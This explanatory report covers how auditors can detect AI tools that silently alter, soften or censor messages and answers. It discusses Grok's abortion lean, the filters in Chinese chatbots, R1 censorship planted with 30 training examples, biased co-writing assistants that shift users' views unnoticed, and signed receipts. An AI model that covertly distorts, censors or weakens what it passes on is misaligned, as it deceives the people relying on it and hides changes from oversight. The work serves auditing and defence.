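*Opposition bias* = share of pro-life claims on pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims on pro-life posts

The support bias was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38, and the opposition bias was 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08. These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for similarities between claims about the same post, so they differ a little from simple subtraction. Grok's bias was mainly in backing up pro-life posts more often, and it was only slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice ones.

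X's instructions contained four guidelines about content. The team left out each in turn and repeated the test. Asking for relevant and surprising context made more claims neutral, while asking for scientific evidence made fewer neutral. The third guideline reads "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Adding it to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones.

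| | Support bias | Opposition bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With all four guidelines | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.38) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Increase due to the third guideline | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |

Without the third guideline, neither bias was statistically significant, though both may not have been zero. Subtracting the figures suggests a remaining support bias of about 0.04, but 78 posts are too few to tell whether a bias that small is real.

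The evidence that this guideline matters is stronger than the evidence about how biased Grok is overall. The posts weren't matched pairs, so the pro-life posts may have contained more statements Grok could back up with facts. The judge may also have labeled too many claims as pro-life. It learned the categories from 15 example sentences, one of which appeared twice. But the posts and the judge stayed the same when the guideline was removed, so neither problem easily explains why the bias shrank.

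The test can't show which words in the guideline were responsible. "Based" is internet slang for speaking one's mind without caring who objects, and is especially popular on the political right, so it could have an effect of its own. Testing the guideline without that word, and then without the phrase about mainstream narratives, would help separate their effects.

The guideline also can't explain Grok's lean on abortion by itself, because it doesn't mention abortion. Grok presumably learned in training which views on abortion count as mainstream. Another model might respond differently to the same guideline. The audit covered only abortion, and Grok might lean another way on other topics.

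The audit team also tested a reconstruction of the feature by sending the published instructions to Grok 4.1 Fast through xAI's API, with web search and X search switched on. But the live button might use another model or an extra filter, and the API and web versions of a chatbot can behave differently. Most operators don't publish their instructions, so auditors can't reconstruct their features this way.

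### Signs of a filter

A filter is separate from the model, so it can leave traces of its own. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), looked for such traces in Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 potentially sensitive questions, five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to compare what each service sent with what the page displayed.

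Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it, so the point where the pieces stop helps show where a filter acted.

| When the block happened | What the traffic contained | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model answered | An error or a fixed refusal, with no search and no answer | Qwen returned an error code that named the input stage |
| After a web search | Search results, then an error or a fixed refusal | Kimi removed its search results and sent a filter error |
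| During or after writing | Some or all of an answer | Qwen sent an answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the page showed a content warning |

Baidu-Chat's output blocks were the hardest for a user to recognize. The service sent the whole answer to the browser, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. The researchers ruled out a slow browser because particular questions kept producing the same result. A user who saw only the page could easily have blamed the model for giving a short answer.

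Repeating a question also helps to show whether a filter checks the input or the output. An input filter checks the same text every time, so its result rarely changes, while an output filter checks a new answer that may or may not contain a forbidden name. This explains why most of these services blocked the same inputs in every round but blocked answers far less consistently.

An intermittent result can also originate in the model. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, one of the five answers said that he hadn't been, and called his departure a "normal cadre rotation". The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The researchers attribute the denial to the model's training, because it arrived normally, with no sign of a block.

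That kind of change is the most relevant to AI intermediaries and the hardest to trace. If the building's app runs its filter on a server and sends only the final text, the traffic to the owner's phone will look normal whichever layer changed the letter. The auditor may still notice a sentence that breaks off, the same stock phrase in unrelated letters, or a reply that arrives too fast for a model to have written it. These are only clues, because a model can also repeat itself and a server can store old replies.

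### Running the model without the service

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model without the company's instructions and filters. If an alteration still appears in that copy, the instructions and filters can't be its only cause. When Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online service with a copy on their own server, most of the soft moderation remained in the copy.

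*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects that are sensitive in China, R1 skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favorable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. This happened even in privately run copies of the model.

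The team collected about 10,000 English prompts that had this effect. They first discarded any prompt that OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini-high, or Meta's Llama 3, flagged as harmful, to avoid mistaking ordinary safety training for political censorship. This was a risk because o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese subjects. R1's censored replies to the remaining prompts were 97.3% stock answers and 2.7% refusals.

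Naseh and colleagues then tried the same prompts in other languages and on related models:

| Model and language | Censored replies |
| --- | --- |
| R1, English | 100% |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's answers, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The first figure is 100% by design, because the team kept only the prompts that R1 censored in English. This makes every other row look milder than it would on a neutral set of prompts. Still, the gap between R1 and V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek used in making R1, is very large, which suggests that R1's later training introduced much of the censorship.

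Another experiment in the paper shows that this can take very little training. The researchers added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The trained model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores on math and science tests stayed broadly the same. With only 10 stock answers, the rate was 82%, and with 10 identical refusals it was 98.5%.

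Standard tests of ability would therefore be unlikely to reveal such a change. The planted behavior also spread. The model censored other sensitive subjects more often and sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. So an auditor who finds strange behavior on one subject can't assume somebody trained the model on that subject.

A developer could add 30 such examples on purpose, or pick them up by accident when training on another model's answers. Such training doesn't always pass on censorship, though. DeepSeek trained the six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, and they picked up almost none of R1's censorship.

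A local copy's behavior still reflects both the original training text and the later training. If the developer also publishes the model as it was before the later training, the auditor can compare the two versions. Few companies behind commercial messaging products publish either version, so this test is often unavailable.

### Bias from censored training text

A model can also reflect censorship that its developer had nothing to do with. If a government removes certain opinions from the web, they will be rarer in the data used to train models. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked for this effect by comparing Simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China mostly uses, with Traditional ones, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. The same sentence can be written in either, so the comparison largely avoids differences in translation.

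The researchers prompted seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The 1,147 sensitive subjects included censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 random nouns served as controls. They asked each question ten times in Simplified Chinese characters and ten times in Traditional. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional answer described camps, surveillance and genocide.

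The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference between the scripts when the prompts were in Chinese.

| Measure | Sensitive subjects | Random nouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of refusals | 6 | 1 |
| How opinionated the answers were | 4 | 2 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 2 |
| Association with positive and negative words | 3 | 3 |

Of the 28 tests on sensitive subjects, 17 found a difference between the scripts, compared with 8 of the 28 on random nouns. This suggests that censorship matters, but 8 is far more than chance would normally produce, so the scripts must also differ for other reasons. The sensitive set was also more than twice as large, which makes small differences easier to detect. Comparing the size of the gap between the scripts in the two sets, as *D* does, would be fairer.

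The refusals are especially hard to interpret. Overall, the models refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, which isn't an obvious result of learning from censored text. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias.

The resemblance measure has a weakness too, because it may partly reflect writers' style rather than what they are allowed to say. It comes from a classifier that Ahmed and colleagues trained to tell articles in Baidu's online encyclopedia, which follows Chinese censorship rules, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*, but those two groups of writers can also differ in style.

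The researchers confirmed that censored text was available for models to learn from. They searched Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages, for 326 Chinese government and state media sites and found material from 325. Developers trained Llama and GPT-3 on Common Crawl, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't published the training data of the models in the study, so the researchers say they can't firmly establish the cause. A more decisive test would be to train two small models on the same text, with the censored sites removed for one.

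Another test used English prompts and asked for answers in one script or the other. The bias generally shrank but didn't disappear, so the language of the answer seems to matter as well as the language of the question. This could affect a translator that has to write in Simplified Chinese. However, a translator works from the original message and doesn't need to recall what the web says about the Uyghurs. The study tested only requests for information, so we don't know how much of the bias would carry over to translation.

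### When a pattern suits a government

If models can learn censorship from the web, their behavior can match a government's wishes without an order from that government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives a large example of such a match. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and their leaders.

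The study covers five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of requests about the second. The Board sent the requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so the restrictive laws didn't apply to the person asking.

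This is roughly what the restrictive governments would want, but there are ordinary explanations. The training text may contain many warnings about insulting the Thai king, for instance, or the developers may have taught their models to keep users out of danger. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often mentioned legal and safety risks and seldom praised the government. Several developers also tell their users to obey local laws, and a model might apply that principle too broadly.

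The Oversight Board examined only outputs and says it can't determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, contrasts deliberate censorship with poor checking by the companies, which he thinks could explain many of the effects. The study doesn't rule out government pressure. The ten models came from six developers, including DeepSeek, so the cause may differ between companies.

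The models' own explanations don't establish why they refused. Some cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then produced the requested flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. A model can produce a plausible reason without a record of why it refused. An auditor can use such a reason to choose her next test, but not as proof that a rule exists.

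### Evidence of intent

Outputs are weak evidence of intent when innocent causes would produce much the same outputs. The usual formula for updating a belief makes this clear:

*Odds after the test* = odds before the test × (chance of the pattern with a deliberate rule / chance of the pattern without one)

The following invented numbers compare a model that protects a famous ruler with an app that protects Mr Doyle:

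| | Famous ruler | Mr Doyle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a deliberate rule, before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the pattern if there is a rule | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the pattern if there isn't | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of a deliberate rule, after the test | 14% | 83% |

The test hardly changes the probability for the ruler, because the model was trained on thousands of texts about him and could have learned to be cautious from any of them. Its training data probably contains nothing about the manager of one apartment building. If the app consistently protects Mr Doyle, but not other people whose names are swapped in for his, somebody has probably given it information about him.

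Even then, the auditor would know only that there is probably a rule, not why somebody made it. The owner may have listed all staff names to stop tenants from harassing cleaners. The auditor can test this by sending complaints about the cleaners and the night caretaker. If the app protects everyone on the staff, a general policy is more likely than a favor to Mr Doyle.

Laws can show that a company has to filter something. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that Chinese developers must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register a public AI service before launching it, so at least some filtering by Chinese chatbots is presumably deliberate. But a general duty to censor doesn't show that the government ordered a particular deletion, because the keyword lists are secret and services in the same country behave very differently. In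 the tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, and Doubao blocked 14.

Claims about a company's motives need similar care. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July about developers who train models to "surreptitiously" distort answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers it speculative that developers do this. An audit of outputs could show that a model's answers were distorted, but it would rarely show that the developer wanted the distortion or tried to hide it.

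Better evidence would come from inside the company. An instruction or keyword list that names the protected person is strong evidence of a deliberate rule, especially with a record of who added it and when. Emails or government requests could show why the rule was added. Internal test results could show that the company knew about the effect before launch. X's guideline for Grok is weaker evidence because it is so general.

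An auditor can also find out how a company responds once it knows about the problem. She can send the owner her results and the letters behind them, ask for an explanation, and repeat the audit a month later. If the app still drops accusations against Mr Doyle, the owner can no longer say he didn't know. He may still not have intended it, since he might have asked the app's maker for a repair that failed. His emails to the maker would help show whether he asked.

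## How much small changes matter to readers and to public opinion

The owner could accept every number in an audit and still argue that the changes are too small to matter. A low p-value doesn't rule this out, because with enough letters an auditor can detect a difference that no reader would notice. The auditor must also show how the changes affect the people in a single exchange or many readers collectively.

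### Harm in a single message

Suppose a tenant writes to her neighbors, "Don't use the lift. The brake failed this morning." The app shortens this to "Problem with the lift brake this morning." Both texts describe the same event, but the second leaves out the warning. The change is serious if even one neighbor takes the lift.

Averages can hide losses like this. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) checked 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. The rewrites stayed close to the originals as measured by embeddings, but they lost some numbers and capitalized terms, and the share lost depended on the version. A missing number may be harmless, or it may be important, such as a dose. The study didn't estimate how often these losses changed the substance of an abstract.

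*Same Change, Different Meaning* warns that once an automated check has approved a rewrite, the next reader may see the approval but never see a qualifier that was in the original. Later readers may then have no way to recover it.

Before the test, the auditor should list the details whose loss could hurt someone, such as warnings, deadlines, sums of money and the word "not". She should report each of these losses individually as well as in the average. One confirmed case is enough to justify a repair, and the rate of loss helps show how urgent the repair is.

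A weakened complaint is harder to judge, because the harm depends on what the recipient would have done with the original. The auditor can test this too, by showing the original to half of a group of property managers and the softened version to the other half, then asking them all how soon they would send an engineer.

### Small shifts across many messages

A shift that makes no difference to most letters can still matter across a thousand of them. Suppose the owner deals first with any complaint that scores above 75 on a 100-point anger scale. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, about 48 complaints in 1,000 qualify. If an app lowered every letter's score by three points, which few readers would notice, only about 31 would qualify, and about a third of the urgent complaints would no longer be dealt with first.

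Peer review may provide a real example. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where an earlier analysis had found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Nobody could detect this pattern from a single generous review. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient, so the AI may not explain the whole gap.

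Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence per round and asked how much they would entrust to the writer of a political paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's side on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did.

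Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most. The extra persuasion was 2.87 points in those cases and was not significant where the AI had changed impressions little. But the measure of change included how clear and informative the paragraph seemed, and the AI changed weak paragraphs most. Some of the extra persuasion may therefore come from better writing rather than from a distorted opinion.

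These experiments also don't show that AI shifts public opinion in one direction. If AI makes writers on both sides more persuasive, the effects could cancel out. A shift in average opinion requires a consistent push towards one side, like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in AI rewrites of posts.

### A model of how a bias spreads

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a social network to see what such a push could do over time. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor), the same scale as the study's position scores. In each round, an AI edits every post, pulling it slightly towards a fixed position called the AI's neutral point. People then read their contacts' edited posts and form a new opinion by mixing their original one with what they read.

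Readers take the edited posts for their contacts' real views, and their own opinions move slightly towards them. Their next posts reflect these new opinions, and the AI shifts those posts towards its own opinion too. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" that everyone in the network shares and whose opinion never changes.

In symbols, person *i*'s next opinion is:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ* × *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) × Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × *y*ⱼ(*t*)

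Here *x*ᵢ(0) is the person's original opinion, and *λ* is stubbornness, the weight she gives it. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to contact *j*, and her shares add up to 1. The opinion she reads in *j*'s post is *y*ⱼ. In the simplest version of the model, the AI produces it from *j*'s actual opinion *x*ⱼ like this:

*y*ⱼ = *m* × *x*ⱼ + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

The neutral point is *ν*, and 1 − *m* is the AI's strength. If *m* were 1, the AI would change nothing.

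The result is easiest to calculate if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, which means that the attention each person receives from others also adds up to 1. Pairs of friends who influence each other equally meet this condition, but a celebrity with a million followers doesn't. Under balanced influence, the average opinion would stay where it started if there were no AI. With the AI, it settles at a value *a* that one more round leaves unchanged, where *a*₀ is the starting average:

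*a* = *λ* × *a*₀ + (1 − *λ*) × (*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *ν*)

The one-off bias is the average change the AI makes to people's original opinions in a single edit, (1 − *m*) × (*ν* − *a*₀). Solving for *a* gives the total shift:

*a* − *a*₀ = one-off bias × (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose *λ* is 0.3, *m* is 0.9, the neutral point is 0.8 and the starting average is 0.4. The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.89, so the total shift is about 0.076. The average rises from 0.400 to 0.428 after one round, 0.446 after two and 0.457 after three, then levels off near 0.476 because people's original opinions limit the shift.

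Stubbornness makes a large difference. The table keeps the other numbers the same:

| Stubbornness (*λ*) | Multiplier | Total shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.189 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.016 |

The network amplifies the bias only when *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*, which here means when stubbornness (*λ*) is below about 0.47. Above that value, public opinion shifts less than the AI shifts a single post.

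### Simulations and their assumptions

Real networks aren't balanced, so the researchers also ran simulations on parts of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers estimated the AI's effect from Gemma 3 12B's actual rewrites. In the simulations, only some users had the AI edit their posts.

In one simulation, the average opinion started against abortion and stayed there without AI. As more users adopted the AI, the average moved in favor. Across topics, a larger bias in the rewrites generally went with a larger shift in the same direction. With 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

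That figure is the top of a range. In the simple formula, a multiplier of 8.9 would require stubbornness, the weight people give their original opinion, to be below about 0.10. The simulations don't follow the formula exactly, but they also produced larger shifts when users were less stubborn. Even with a multiplier of 8.9, a bias of 0.002 would produce a shift of only about 0.018.

The researchers chose the stubbornness values rather than measuring them. Earlier experiments support the general idea that people combine their own opinions with those of others, and people defer to an AI in some settings. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% where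 it agreed. But people who defer to an AI when judging faces may not do so on issues like abortion.

In the main simulations, adopters also use the AI for every post, however strong their opinions become. In another version, people with stronger opinions used the AI less, and people became less stubborn as their contacts' posts moved away from their original view. The average opinion ended further in the AI's direction when AI use fell more steeply with strong opinions, but less far when stubbornness fell more easily. The second result is surprising because lower stubbornness increased the shift in the main simulations. For this version, the team reported final averages rather than differences from a run without AI, so some of the change may not be due to the AI.

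The model assumes that the same AI stays in place throughout, but LinkedIn withdrew its tool for improving posts in 2026, after more than two years. And if the classifiers mistook some upbeat writing for support, the estimated bias used in the simulations was too large. The model shows that a small, consistent bias could grow under plausible conditions, but nobody has yet measured this on a real platform, and the researchers call for a large study of users.

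### Whether writers notice

A bias can spread this way only if people post what the AI gives them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

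AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or was influencing them. Even people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs were heavily influenced. The researchers found a similar effect with a different topic.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant and playing back each person's session. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had decided what to say next. People then stopped thinking of ideas and started checking whether they agreed with the AI's.

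One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another saw that the text had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, knowing they could always change it back. Some resisted, including one who noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, but still accepted a few while exploring how the tool worked.

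The researchers also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. People who saw suggestions about a topic, such as mental health, were much more likely to write about it, even in the parts they typed themselves. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. The interviews are better evidence that suggestions changed people's plans.

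These assistants were deliberately biased and used a GPT-3 model, so the size of the effect may not apply to ordinary products. In the opinion model, people's views change only through what they read from others. If writing with a biased AI also changes the writer's own view, as these experiments suggest, the model may underestimate the shift in opinion.

People seem to check fluent text less in other settings too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know where scientific abstracts came from thought the AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. They were also more confident in their edits to those abstracts.

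Reducing political exaggeration in AI-written text can make writers like the text less. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI models from making people's political views look more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several drafts and picking the one that a separate model predicted would be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident. A company that judges its writing tool by how often people accept the text would therefore have a reason not to fix the exaggeration.

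### Rewriting instead of deleting

There is a good argument for some rewriting. If the building's app deleted every message with a swear word, the owner would never learn that the resident's father has nobody to ring at night. A version without "bloody" would at least tell the owner that. The message loses some force, but the sender gets an answer and the conversation can go on.

In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a University of Warwick working paper, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) compared the two approaches on 5 million US political tweets. They scored each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1 and turned all the tweets into embeddings. Then they measured how far the average and spread of the embeddings moved when they deleted the toxic tweets.

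Deleting tweets with a score above 0.8 removed only 3% of the collection but changed its content about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6%. Deleting the same number of random tweets made almost no difference. Besides insults, the topics that lost the most included racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter, so deletion removed part of the political debate along with the abuse.

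The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the tweets that scored above 0.5. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rephrasing the tweets changed the collection less than deleting them did. The advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, because many contained little except insults. It grew as the researchers lowered the threshold and included tweets that also made a point. Rephrasing also helped less on topics where much of the discussion was toxic.

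This supports rewriting over deletion for the debate as a whole, but it doesn't show that each person's message kept its meaning. If the AI swapped two users' opinions, the average and spread of opinions would stay the same. The rephrased tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but a score that high doesn't rule out a reversed meaning.

In one of the paper's examples, the AI changed a tweet accusing the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes into a statement that people have described him "in various ways, including controversial ones". The accusation disappeared, but the author's name would still be on the tweet. In another example, the AI replaced crude names for groups of people with polite ones but kept the proposal to put them all on an island. A change like this may lower the toxicity score without removing the hostile idea.

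Human reviewers have also found AI rewrites of abusive text unreliable. For *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), the model Qwen-Max replaced only the toxic parts of Chinese sentences and was supposed to keep their emotion. Reviewers accepted 482 rewrites as they were and corrected 1,085, so more than two thirds of the rewrites they kept needed correction. They discarded 2,856 cases as too toxic to use and set aside another 709 because the sentences weren't toxic to begin with.

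This research still mostly assumes that rewriting keeps a conversation going. Habibi and colleagues predicted that the rephrased tweets would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals, but nobody posted them, and likes and retweets don't measure replies. They cite earlier research in which rephrasing helped people communicate across party lines. They also acknowledge that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative, and that it can accidentally change meaning.

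Comparing rewriting only with deletion may also make rewriting look better than it is. An app can often deliver a rude message unchanged or ask the sender to reword it. The resident might gladly drop "bloody" to get the message through, but he would probably object if the app also turned "disgrace" into "a little disappointing". An auditor can send rude messages that contain a serious complaint and check whether the app removes only the rude words or also softens the complaint.

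## Notices, records and laws that would make alteration visible

An app can also rewrite a message and tell people that it did. Roblox, a game platform popular with children and teenagers, began doing this in March 2026. Its filters used to replace swearing with hashmarks. Now an AI model rephrases the message, so "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat gets a notice of the change.

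Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* gives the example of a player who tries to warn a friend about a monster. Because the warning contains a swear word, the friend sees only "###########". Roblox's rephrasing feature would let a reworded warning through. It works only in chat inside games, and only for players whose age Roblox has checked. Swearing still breaks the rules, and repeat offenders face the same penalties as before. Roblox admits that it won't always rephrase messages perfectly, but it hopes to stop using hashmarks entirely.

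### What a notice leaves out

| Fact | Sender | Other players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system changed the message | Told | Told |
| The new wording | Visible | Visible |
| The original wording | Known, because she typed it | Roblox mentions no way to see it |
| Whether the meaning survived | Can judge for herself | Can only guess |

Hashmarks show the reader where something is missing, but when a sentence is rephrased, the notice is the only sign of a change. This matters little for swearing, because most players can guess which word was there. But Roblox describes profanity as a starting point. If it began rephrasing insults or accusations too, the same notice could mean a lost swear word in one message and a lost complaint in the next. Players who see the notice many times a day for trivial changes would probably start to ignore it.

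Notices also let an auditor test whether an app discloses every change it makes. Suppose she sends 1,000 messages between two accounts, and the app changes 80 of them but announces only 76 of the changes. She should look first at the four messages changed without notice, especially if they all mention the same person.

Anyone comparing results from before and after a company introduces notices has to be careful, because people may write differently once they know about the filter. When Roblox tested warnings and time-outs in an earlier experiment, the number of filtered messages fell by 5%. A drop in alterations can therefore mean that users have started to censor themselves.

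### What other remedies prove

Several other remedies would give readers more information than a notice.

| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The app admits to changing something | What changed, and by how much |
| "Show original" button | What the app presents as the original | Whether the sender really wrote it |
| Marked-up comparison | Which words differ between the two texts the app supplies | Whether the differences matter |
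| Signature on the sender's text | The signed text is exactly what the sender signed | What happened to a delivered text that doesn't match |
| Signed receipts | Which company says it changed the text, and at which step | Whether the change was fair |

A marked-up comparison is most useful when both texts are in the same language, as with drafting and moderation, because in a translation it would mark every word. The comparison would show the tenant that her writing tool had added "I know Mr Doyle is doing his best". Röttger and colleagues gave their writers a general warning, which had no reliable effect. A comparison might work better because it points to a particular change, but their experiment didn't test this.

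The tenant's phone can digitally sign her letter with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the letter hasn't changed. Changing even a comma makes the check fail, and so does an honest translation, so the app would have to deliver the signed original along with the translation. The app could also remove the signature, which the owner would notice only if he expected one.

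End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable between the sender's and recipient's devices, but it can't stop an AI on either device from changing the text. Similarly, if a phone signs a message after a drafting tool has edited it, the digital signature authenticates the edited version.

### Signed receipts for one letter

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts for every step between a request to a language model and the reply. The proposal responds to an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known companies' models. Nearly 46% of the access points tested failed a check of which model was answering. AEX (short for "attestation extension") adds a signed statement to each reply and leaves the rest unchanged.

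The receipts rely on fingerprints, which are 64-character strings that a standard function called SHA-256 computes from a text of any length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing "will" to "may" produces a completely different one. Finding two texts that share a fingerprint is practically impossible.

AEX covers a program's exchange with a model, so using it for messages between people takes some adaptation. Suppose the tenant's phone asks the building's app to translate her Portuguese letter, and then forwards the English version to the owner:

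1. The phone sends the letter to the app with a random number and a demand for a signed reply. If the app can't provide one, it should return an error instead of an unsigned translation.
2. The app adds the instruction "Be respectful towards staff". It signs a receipt stating that it turned request *A* into request *B*, giving only the fingerprints of the two.
3. The company that runs the model translates the letter and signs a receipt for translation *C*.
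4. A filter in the app deletes the sentence about Mr Doyle. The app signs a receipt stating that it turned translation *C* into translation *D*.
5. The app signs a final statement that connects the requests to translation *D*, and attaches the receipts.
6. The phone calculates the fingerprints of the request it sent and the translation it received. It checks that they match *A* and *D*, that the signatures are valid and come from companies it trusts, and that no step is missing from the chain.

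If someone altered the translation after step 5, its fingerprint would no longer match *D*, and the phone would report tampering. If everything matches, the tenant learns that the app changed her request once and the translation once.

She doesn't learn what the changes were, because the fingerprints look equally different whether the filter corrected a comma or deleted an accusation. A receipt can carry a short label for the policy behind a change, but the signer chooses the label, and "tidy-up" could describe either edit. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove a change was "semantically correct, reasonable, or minimal".

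AEX doesn't rule out hidden instructions either. If the phone trusts a dishonest app, the app can run the letter through a second model and sign the result without disclosing the second model. A receipt also covers only the text that reached the phone, not what the screen displays. Baidu-Chat's output blocks, which sent a whole answer to the browser but showed only part of it, could pass this check.

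Receipts would be more useful in a later dispute. If a regulator made the app hand over translation *C*, the auditor could calculate its fingerprint and confirm that the model company had signed that text, so the app couldn't substitute a milder version. This works only if somebody has kept the text, because it can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

The random number in step 1 protects privacy. Without it, someone who saw the fingerprint of a short request could try likely texts until one matched. The receipts can still reveal which companies handled the letter.

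Many models send their replies in pieces, so AEX also links the fingerprints of the pieces:

*Chain after piece i* = SHA-256(*chain after piece i − 1*, *fingerprint of piece i*)

Removing or reordering pieces changes the final value. If the app has rewritten the reply, the phone can't verify any of it until the end.

Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. A prototype took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to check a reply, depending on the type of reply. But the test ran entirely on one computer with a simulated model, so it is unclear how well the system would work between real companies.

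The owner also can't check fingerprint *A* without the tenant's request, which includes her original letter. The simplest improvement is to send him the letter along with the translation. He could then paste it into another translator or ask a Portuguese speaker to read it, and would learn far more than he could from a receipt.

### Developers' own rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, Claude should be open about declining a task, and passing off a deliberately watered-down result as full help is a form of dishonesty. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has been based on faithfulness to human intent since a revision in October 2026.

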